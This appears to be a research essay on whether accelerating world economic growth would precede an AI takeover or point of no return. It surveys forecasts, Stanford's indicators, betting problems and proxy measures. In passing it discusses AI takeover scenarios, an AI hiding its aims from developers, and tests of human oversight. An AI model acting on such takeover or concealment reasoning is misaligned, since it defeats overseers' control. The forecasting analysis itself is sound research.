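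Yudkowsky was right that huge sums could go into AI without much effect on the rest of the economy. He pointed out that the values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel production. When Christiano described Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, Yudkowsky expected bureaucratic obstacles to keep this from adding much to GDP, though he accepted that the spending itself might add hundreds of billions a year. American data in 2026 look rather like what he expected. Christiano's more important forecast, a year of 10 per cent world growth before any catastrophe, is still far from coming true.

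### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) covers 12 indicators of economic effects that should change if AI is transforming the economy. By design, it excludes more speculative early signs.

For each indicator, the researchers use data from before 2020, mostly starting in 1997, to estimate its trend and how much it usually fluctuates. They then simulate many histories in which the indicator stays around its 2010 level. They count the indicator as mild evidence of transformation if its average over the latest year is higher than in at least 80 per cent of these simulations, and as strong evidence if it is higher than in at least 95 per cent. An indicator in the bottom 20 per cent counts as contradictory evidence.

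| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Growth of output, of output per hour and of total factor productivity; growth of energy use; two measures of how much of an industry's revenue ends up with owners of capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; electricity generation; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets |
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of national income; the share of business assets consisting of software and research |

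All three measures of growth in output and productivity are neutral, and the researchers see no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of the 12 indicators count as mild or strong evidence, but this is weaker support than it seems. If nothing unusual were happening, about one in five, or two or three of the 12, would still count by chance. The researchers also compare each indicator with its 2010 level, so one that has been rising steadily since before modern AI can end up in a high category. Both indicators rated as strong evidence are continuing long upward trends.

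Real interest rates can respond to expected growth before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* rated interest rates as neutral, and the newer version of the project rates them as mild evidence. However, governments have also been borrowing heavily and investors have worried about inflation, so higher rates may not reflect expectations of an AI boom.

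### Slow adoption or missing abilities

There are two ways to explain why output has barely responded to AI. AI may already be able to raise growth considerably, but firms may not have learned to use it yet. Or it may still lack abilities that faster growth requires.

Furman favours the first explanation, arguing that firms could still make large gains if AI stopped improving today, because they use only a small part of what it can do. The low adoption rate in the Federal Reserve review fits this. METR's judgement tasks point towards the second, because a system that cannot tell a useful test from a useless one still needs a person to direct it. The study of GitHub developers fits both, because people may review AI's code either to catch mistakes that only they would notice or because their company has not yet changed its rules.

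If the first explanation is right, the growth capability in the earlier inequality has arrived and the growth lag has begun. If the second is right, that capability has not yet arrived, so we cannot use the data to estimate how long the lag will be. Either way, AI's measured abilities grew more than twentyfold while world output rose by less than 7 per cent. This is good support for Kokotajlo's premise that capability can advance far ahead of growth, and it means we cannot infer from ordinary growth that AI has stopped improving.

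There is much less support for his further claim that the takeover capability might come early. METR's tasks do not measure whether a model could win over a government or hide its aims from its developers for years. Checking whether a model has succeeded at either is slow and difficult, so the training methods that made AI so good at programming may not work as well here. If so, AI could become able to automate a great deal of office work before it gains political skill, and firms would have more time to raise output first.

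The data better support the route in which research tools improve one another, because much of AI research is writing code and running experiments with measurable results. But someone still has to choose which experiments are worth running. If AI remains poor at this, human researchers will limit how fast an AI company can make progress, just as human programmers now limit how much software reaches users.

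## What forecasters expect, and why the order of events is hard to bet on

AI's measured abilities have grown much faster than economic output, and many economists expect growth to stay modest even if AI overtakes people at most kinds of work. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities surveyed five groups about the American economy (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). They surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and 401 members of the public.

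Respondents spent about eight hours each on the survey, so their answers are more considered than those in most surveys. But only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this.

### Growth under three levels of AI

Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by the end of 2030. AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anybody was using it that way. The table gives the economists' average probability for each level and their median forecasts of average yearly American economic growth over five years.

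| AI by the end of 2030 | Examples of what it can do | Probability | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate progress | Nearly all such jobs of up to five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid progress | Outperforming every freelance programmer; running companies as well as highly competent chief executives | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
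| All things considered | | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The other groups' overall growth forecasts for 2025–29 were almost identical, at 2.4 or 2.5 per cent. Their forecasts for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, differed more, with medians of 4.0 per cent among superforecasters, 4.5 per cent among the public and 5.3 per cent among the two AI groups combined. All of these are below Kokotajlo's 9 per cent and far below the 30 per cent that marks explosive growth.

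The forecast of 3.3 per cent is less surprising given the dates involved. It covers growth up to the beginning of 2030, but AI has until the end of 2030 to reach the level described. An economist could expect an enormous boom in 2031 and still give a low figure. The forecast for 2045–49 doesn't have this problem, because firms would have had about 15 years to use the technology. Even for that period, the typical economist saw only a one in ten chance of growth above 7 per cent.

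The economists mostly cited slow adoption to explain their forecasts. They pointed to past delays with electricity and computers, and to shortages of power, chips and data centres. They also expected ageing populations and trade wars to hold growth back. Karger and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

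These forecasts are not evidence against an early takeover. If the economists are right, AI able to run a large company could exist for well over a decade while growth stayed under 4 per cent. A takeover at any time in those years would come before growth accelerated.

The economists also disagreed much more about what AI would do to growth than about how capable it would become. For 2045–49, differences over growth at a given level of AI accounted for 19 per cent of the variance in their forecasts. Differences over the level of AI accounted for 0.3 per cent, and nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 19 per cent may reflect different ideas of what "rapid progress" includes. Still, better forecasts of AI capability would do little to narrow these economists' forecasts of when growth will rise.

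### What the survey left out

The study's outcomes do not include a takeover or a loss of human control. The closest question was whether leading AI systems in 2030 would generally do what people asked while "avoiding obvious harms".

Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter growth of −100 per cent if, for example, they thought human economic activity would have ceased, so the forecasts could account for extinction. They also asked for a low forecast, with a 10 per cent chance that growth would fall below it. Someone who gave extinction a 15 per cent chance should therefore have entered −100 per cent as the low forecast. The economists' median low forecast for 2045–49 after rapid progress was 1 per cent, so at least half of them apparently gave extinction less than a 10 per cent chance.

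That instruction doesn't cover a takeover in which people go on working and shopping. A respondent who expected AI to control the government by 2040 while the economy grew by 4 per cent a year would have entered 4 per cent.

Some respondents raised the subject themselves. One economist wrote that after rapid progress "humanity could lose control" and most of civilisation might be destroyed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports that some of those who forecast the fastest growth thought the United States might no longer exist. But we can't tell from these comments how many respondents expected a takeover, or whether they expected it before a boom.

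### Odds of different things

People who have argued about which would come first have published many probabilities, but for different events. Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff, which rose from about 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, is about economic growth. He also gave a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent that a single power would halt economic growth before output had ever doubled in four years, in which case takeover would clearly have come first.

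Kokotajlo's recent forecasts are mostly about capability, and they have changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues including Kokotajlo, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

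In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. They also disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, which matters more for takeover than the date does.

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent within one year, and near 50 per cent over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano wants a pause until AI is much safer and more secure.

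| Forecaster and date | Event | Type | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, early 2020s | World output doubles in one year without first doubling over four | Growth | About 30%, later 40–50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | Takeover | 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if companies take no proactive steps | Takeover | Near 50% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Capability | Over 50% |
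| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | Capability | About 20% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Capability | Median date 2040 |

A takeover within the three years Christiano gives odds for would leave little time for the slow takeoff he described in 2018, which includes a four-year doubling of world output. If output grows by 3.1 per cent in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25 per cent a year from 2027 to 2029 to double over the four years to the end of 2029. Unless growth reaches that rate almost immediately, the takeover would come before the doubling. Annual growth might still pass 9 per cent before the takeover, say in 2028.

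We can't work out the order from separate odds like these. A 50 per cent chance of takeover by late 2029 is compatible with growth accelerating before every such takeover or before none. Forecasters would have to estimate directly how likely each event is to come first.

### A bet that only one side could collect

A bet would be one way to get such an estimate. When Christiano proposed betting in 2021 on a year of 10 per cent world growth "before doom", Yudkowsky wanted to exclude growth that was only recovery from a pandemic. They could have agreed on a definition, but Christiano immediately pointed out a worse problem, telling Yudkowsky that "you don't get to win until doom" (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

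Suppose each of them stakes $100. If growth reaches 10 per cent, Yudkowsky pays Christiano $100. If everyone dies first, Yudkowsky wins, but nobody is alive to pay him. His expected loss is $10 if he thinks growth has a 10 per cent chance of coming first, and $90 if he thinks the chance is 90 per cent. He can't make money either way, so if he refused the bet, we couldn't infer which order he expects.

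The bet could also reward the wrong side, because it tests whether rapid growth comes before the catastrophe rather than before the point of no return, which is what the dispute is about. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, growth becomes extreme only after people have probably lost control, but well before almost everyone dies. Christiano would win the bet, even though the year of 10 per cent growth would have come too late to serve as a warning.

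### What surviving worlds leave out

Forecasting contests and prediction markets have the same problem, because they can reward accuracy only if somebody is left to check the result. Consider 100 equally likely futures up to the end of 2040, with invented numbers:

| Futures | What happens first | Can anyone settle the question? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Growth reaches 10% in some year | Yes |
| 40 | AI takes over and kills everyone | No |
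| 20 | Neither happens by the end of 2040 | Yes |

The true chance that growth reaches 10 per cent before a takeover is 40 per cent. But people can settle the question in only 60 of 100 possible futures, and growth comes first in 40 of those 60. A forecaster who cares only about their payment or score should therefore answer 67 per cent.

The error is larger if the question is which of the two events will come first, and the organisers cancel it if neither happens. Each event comes first in 40 futures, so the true probability is 50 per cent for each. But the question is only ever settled in futures where growth comes first, so the most profitable forecast is a 100 per cent chance of growth first. Forecasters who expected a takeover first would accumulate a record of wrong forecasts, even if they were right about the odds.

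This error always makes growth look more likely to come first, and it gets larger as the danger increases. If a fatal takeover came first in 80 of the 100 futures and growth in ten, the true chance of growth coming first would be 10 per cent, but it would be 50 per cent among the 20 surviving futures. A takeover that left people alive and able to settle their bets would not cause this error, but bettors might disagree for years about whether it had happened.

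### Partial remedies

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something they could check earlier, and considered whether income from AI coding tools would rise smoothly or in jumps. Yudkowsky objected that competition might keep earnings far below the tools' real value. Christiano asked whether graphs of AI performance against model size would look unusual as AI became truly general. Yudkowsky thought the dangerous technology might show no large jump on existing tasks but improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring. They ended the conversation without a bet.

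An early indicator helps decide between the two views only if it is more likely on one than on the other. Suppose smooth progress in coding is 90 per cent likely on Christiano's view and 60 per cent likely on Yudkowsky's. Someone who began with even odds between the two views would be only 60 per cent confident in Christiano's after seeing smooth progress. They would also have learned more about how smoothly AI improves than about which events come first.

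Payment in advance deals with the problem of collecting, because Yudkowsky gets the money while he is alive to spend it. Christiano could pay him $100 now, and Yudkowsky could promise to return $200 if growth reaches 10 per cent by the end of 2040. If Yudkowsky thinks the chance of that is 20 per cent, he expects to repay $40 on average and keep $60. If Christiano thinks the chance is 80 per cent, he expects to receive $160 on average for his $100, so both have a reason to accept.

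In practice, the repayment would have to be larger. Christiano could invest the $100 instead, and at 5 per cent interest he would have $163 after ten years. So he should accept a promise of $200 in ten years only if he thinks the chance of growth is above 81 per cent. He would also have to trust Yudkowsky to keep enough money to repay him.

This contract measures the chance of growth, but it doesn't distinguish takeover from an uneventful future, because Yudkowsky keeps the money in both. A second contract could require him to repay when growth reaches 10 per cent or at the end of 2040, whichever comes sooner. In the example with 100 futures, he would repay the first contract in 40 and the second in 60. Fair odds on the two contracts would imply that growth comes first in 40 futures, neither event happens in 20, and a fatal takeover comes first in the other 40.

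Conditional questions could isolate the lag between AI automation and faster economic growth. For instance, forecasters could estimate the chance that world growth would pass 9 per cent within three years of a company fully automating its AI research. If no company did so by an agreed date, the organisers would cancel the question. A fatal takeover could still leave nobody to settle it, though a shorter period reduces that risk. If the chance of such a takeover were 10 per cent each year, people would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving to settle a one-year question and a 73 per cent chance of surviving to settle a three-year one. However, a shorter question also gives firms less time to raise output.

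Surveys that don't reward accuracy avoid the problem of payment. Karger and colleagues paid respondents for their time and gave prizes for the best written reasons, so respondents had no financial motive to ignore futures in which everyone was dead. A similar survey could ask whether faster growth, a point of no return or neither will come first by 2040. Respondents would have no financial reason to be accurate, but their answers would at least be about the order of events.

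## Which questions growth criteria answer well

People who want a checkable forecast often choose growth, because statisticians will publish the figures whether or not anyone agrees about what AI can do. In a 2025 podcast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, compared their median estimates of when American or world growth would stay above 5 per cent for a couple of years in a row. Erdil expected this in about 35 years and Barnett in 10 to 15.

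Barnett had earlier defended growth criteria in a reply to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had listed ways AI could transform the world without raising growth figures. Statistics might leave out digital economies, AI with the wrong aims might derail civilisation, or people might hold growth back to gain time for safety research. Barnett accepted the list but suspected that rival questions about when AGI will arrive had "drawbacks of equal or greater severity". If he is right, the faults of growth criteria justify dropping them only where another measure does better.

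### Abilities that nobody thought to test

Defining a milestone by abilities requires listing them in advance, and past lists have been poor. Erdil recalls that some people thought AI would be transformative once it could answer common-sense questions, such as what happens to one object when somebody moves another. Models got much better at answering them, but the economy changed little. Erdil expects this to keep happening, because each success reveals another ability that people had overlooked.

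Barnett suggests that people overlook ordinary skills because they admire rare ones, such as proving theorems, even though most paid work depends on skills that nearly everyone has. Erdil described a test in which one of ten files contained a password worth $3, and opening a file cost $1. Finding the password takes about five tries on average, so searching for it loses money on average, but models usually started opening files anyway. Newer models may well pass this test. A firm that relies on AI will still discover any remaining weaknesses, and its output will reflect them even if no researcher has thought to test for them.

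Cotra chose a growth criterion for a similar reason. In the AXRP interview, Cotra said the definition was meant to avoid arguments about whether AI would be one program or many, or whether it could love, and accepted that this left a "lack of concreteness" about what such software would be like.

World output is also hard to fake. In a February 2025 interview with Patel (*Satya Nadella*), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he preferred the benchmark of "the world growing at 10%". He had a commercial interest, because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI at the time excluded any technology that OpenAI's board judged to be AGI. That interest is a good argument for a measure that neither company controls. As Patel pointed out, 10 per cent growth in a $100 trillion world economy means an extra $10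 trillion of output a year. A developer can't produce that much output the way it can raise a test score, by training a model on similar questions.

National growth figures are easier to distort than global ones. Ireland first reported growth of 26 per cent for 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets there. World output is less prone to this problem because moving a patent between countries does not add to the global total.

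### Public money and living standards

If AI transforms the economy without a catastrophe, many of the questions people ask will be about growth. Suppose a government owes as much as its country produces in a year, pays 4 per cent real interest and otherwise balances its budget. After ten years, its debt would be 110 per cent of output if the economy grew 3 per cent a year, but 57 per cent if it grew 10 per cent a year. Interest rates would probably rise in a boom, but even at 9 per cent interest, ten years of 10 per cent growth would reduce the debt to 91 per cent of output. A growth forecast would therefore help a finance ministry plan pensions for 2045, while a date for the point of no return would not.

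Measuring living standards takes a little more than total output. *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek's review of a report on world growth, discusses transformative AI under the heading of "anthropocentric GWP", which raises the question of whose needs the output serves. Suppose output rises from 100 to 130 in a year, and firms put the extra 30 into data centres and robots. Growth is 30 per cent, but households consume the same amount as before. They may benefit later, if they own the robots or can tax them. Consumption per person is therefore a better guide to living standards in the early years of a boom, and wages and benefits show who is paying for that consumption.

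### Two forecasts in one date

Barnett's forecasts also show that a date for rapid growth can obscure an earlier date for the AI abilities needed to produce it. His median forecast was 10 to 15 years or even less for those abilities, and 20 years or slightly more for growth of 30 per cent. He was only 70 to 80 per cent sure that AI as good as humans at everything, and fairly cheap to run, would raise growth above 30 per cent.

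Part of the difference is arithmetic. If the abilities have a 50 per cent chance of existing within 12 years, and a 75 per cent chance of producing explosive growth if they do, the chance of that growth by then is at most 37.5 per cent. It can't reach 50 per cent until the chance that the abilities exist reaches 67 per cent, which may take several more years. Barnett called the later median "almost misleading". Someone who heard only that date would think he expected human-level AI much later than he did.

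Erdil tracks AI companies' revenue, which responds sooner than GDP, and called it a "much more objective measure" than mathematical ability. In late 2023 he expected the leading companies to take about ten years to reach revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion a year. By 2025 OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year and heading for $12 billion, and Erdil shortened his forecasts. That $12 billion was about 0.01 per cent of world output, too little for the change to be visible in GDP. But revenue doesn't reflect any AI that a company keeps for its own research.

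In the podcast, Erdil expected AI to be able to do any remote job in about 30 years, around 2055. By November 2026, his median forecast for full automation, which is harder, was 2040. World growth had hardly changed in between, so it can't have been why he shortened his timeline.

### The assumption of profitable use

Cotra's definition avoids the deployment lag by assuming that people use the software wherever it is profitable. Cotra imagined dropping the software into today's world, where output would then double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. A "virtual human" would be enough, meaning software that can do what a remote worker can do about as well, cheaply and quickly.

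But statisticians can measure only the growth that happened. Estimating the growth that would have happened if every firm had reorganised requires a model, and the estimate depends on what the model holds fixed. For virtual humans, the number of chips the model assumes determines whether the same software counts as transformative. If the world had enough chips to run 10 million virtual humans, they would add about a third of 1 per cent to a workforce of 3 billion. With as many chips as firms could profitably use, there might be billions of virtual humans, but making those chips could take longer than Cotra's couple of years.

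Experts would probably disagree about such cases, as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed about growth at a given level of AI. Cotra's assumption removes the disagreement about slow adoption but leaves those about bottlenecks, new products and scarce resources.

A system can also be dangerous before it meets even this definition. Barnett (2022), in *Updating my AI timelines*, used a 30 per cent growth criterion but thought AI could probably be "highly competent, general, and dangerous" well before it had the potential to produce such growth. AI that writes excellent computer viruses but can do little else might never be transformative in Cotra's sense, no matter how many people used it.

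Barnett's criterion also counts "an event of comparable significance". Some forecasters list such events, including a jump in world energy use or the death of most of humanity. Counting these events stops a catastrophe from being treated as a failure of AI to arrive, but it combines opposite outcomes in one forecast. For example, a 50 per cent chance by 2045 could consist of a 35 per cent chance of a boom, which is the figure an investor needs, and a 15 per cent chance of mass death, which is the figure a safety researcher needs.

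The conditional definition worked well enough for the decision Cotra had in mind. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the chance of transformative AI arriving within 10 to 20 years was at least in the tens of per cent. Cotra said a lower chance would have made slow investments, such as working with high-school students, more attractive. An error of three years would hardly affect that choice, but it could be disastrous for a company deciding whether its safety methods have to be ready this year.

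### Dating the point of no return

The point of no return is even harder to measure than growth under Cotra's assumption, because it depends on what people could still have changed. Suppose two researchers agree about every event from 2027 to 2030. One thinks that in 2027 the best possible effort would have had an 80 per cent chance of preventing disaster, falling to 60 per cent in 2028, 35 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030. This researcher dates the point of no return to 2029, when people lost most of their ability to reduce the risk. The other thinks the chance was never above 2 per cent, because nobody knew how to control a superhuman system, and so puts the date years earlier. An optimist who believes people could always have switched the system off would say there was no point of no return.

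Later events might not settle whether people had passed the point of no return by a given year. Regaining control in 2035 would show that they had not passed it in 2030, but failing in 2035 would leave the question open, since they might have succeeded with more effort. A mistaken announcement that it was too late could even make itself true, if officials believed it and abandoned measures that would have worked.

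Kokotajlo anticipated the reply that world output is "better than nothing" unless critics offer an alternative, and answered that he expected people to find better proxies. Using proxies in this way is a reasonable use of the concept, because people can try to predict a date that they cannot observe. Doctors can't see the day a tumour becomes incurable, for example, so they measure its size and how far it has spread.

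Doctors know which measurements matter because they have followed earlier patients, but nobody has a record of civilisations that did or did not lose control to AI. Kokotajlo's five conditions for a slow takeoff and every measure below therefore rest on arguments about causes, and there are no past cases to show how well they predict the outcome.

### Measures for different questions

| Question | Measure | When it would change | How it could mislead |
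|---|---|---|---|
| Will people be richer? | Consumption per person, wages and benefits | After firms use AI widely | Misses free products and unequal gains |
| Which jobs will go? | Employment and pay by occupation | As firms adopt AI | Trade and retirement also change them |
| When must safety methods be ready? | Speed-up of AI research; share of tasks AI can do | Probably before growth | Developers hold much of the evidence |
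| Who could dominate others? | Concentration of computing power | Before firms train the next systems | The owner of a chip may not control its use |
| Can people correct AI's mistakes? | Tests of human oversight | At any stage | Formal approval may mean little |
| Could AI survive without people? | AI's ability to run its own supply chain | Probably after growth | People may lose control much earlier |

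Total output can hide large changes in particular jobs. In response to the complaint that GDP did not track computers replacing typists, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* asks which measures would have. Suppose typists make up 1 per cent of workers, and computers replace nine-tenths of them over 20 years. If they all find equally productive work elsewhere, output rises by about 0.9 per cent in total, or less than 0.05 percentage points a year. But employment of typists falls by about 11 per cent a year, which any survey of occupations would show.

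Davidson's task-share measure can rise before output does, but it weights tasks by economic value, so a dangerous ability may barely raise it. Suppose lobbyists and political advisers receive 0.1 per cent of all pay. AI that outperformed all of them would raise the measure by only 0.1 percentage points, even if it could win over a government.

The speed of AI research affects safety deadlines more directly. If capabilities start to advance twice as fast, three years of planned safety work has to fit into 18 months, unless AI speeds up that work too. But outsiders depend on developers for evidence of how fast research is moving, as METR did at Anthropic.

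A growth forecast can mislead about how much time safety researchers have. In 2022 Barnett expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years. A reader commenting on *Updating my AI timelines* replied that rules against replacing workers would hardly delay dangerous AI. Barnett answered that governments could also tax AI chips. The reader agreed that limits on development would delay dangerous AI but thought them much harder to achieve. A law that kept AI out of hospitals could therefore move a growth forecast from 2035 to 2040 without giving safety researchers more time.

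Growth is equally uninformative about the balance of power. If five companies each control a fifth of the world's AI chips, the sum of their squared shares, a measure of concentration, is 0.2. If one controls 60 per cent and the other four 10 per cent each, the sum is 0.4, equivalent to two and a half equal companies. Total computing power and world output could be the same in both cases. Chip purchases would show the change before anyone trained a model on the new hardware, but not whether a company had better algorithms, a spy had copied a model, or a customer had rented most of the chips.

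AI's ability to sustain itself is a much later milestone. AI systems and robots would have to run power stations and mines, make chips and repair one another without people. A hostile system that killed everyone before then would probably destroy itself, so this milestone helps to estimate when AI might deliberately cause human extinction. It is a poor deadline for preserving control, because people could lose control while AI still needs them. In *AI 2027*, the AI depends on people's willing work for years after they can no longer stop it.

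Oversight is the closest of these measures to the question of control, but counting signatures would measure it badly. An official who approves 1,000 AI recommendations a day may be reading none of them. Inspectors could insert 100 harmful recommendations and see how many the official rejects, much as airport security services show screeners false images of weapons. They would also have to check whether anyone could act on a rejection, because catching most of the harmful recommendations is little use if the organisation can no longer operate without the AI.

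Growth criteria can also help show when people are losing oversight, even if nobody measures it directly. A reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argues that AI would probably have to automate much of management to transform the economy, and so make many decisions without human approval. If the number of decisions rose in line with output, and people kept checking as many as they do now, the share they check would fall to about 7 per cent of its current level after ten years of 30 per cent annual growth.

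The usefulness of fast growth as a warning sign depends on how often booms happen safely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the point of no return is less than two years away, and that growth already exceeds 9 per cent in half of the cases where it is that close and in 5 per cent of the cases where it is not. Seeing such growth raises the chance of danger from 10 to 53 per cent, while seeing ordinary growth lowers it only to 5.5 per cent. If growth exceeds 9 per cent in only a fifth of the dangerous cases, ordinary growth lowers the chance only to 8.6 per cent. Safe booms might become common if governments restrained AI research but let firms use existing systems freely, as in *AI 2040*. If growth exceeded 9 per cent in half of the safe cases as well as half of the dangerous ones, seeing it would leave the chance of danger at 10 per cent.
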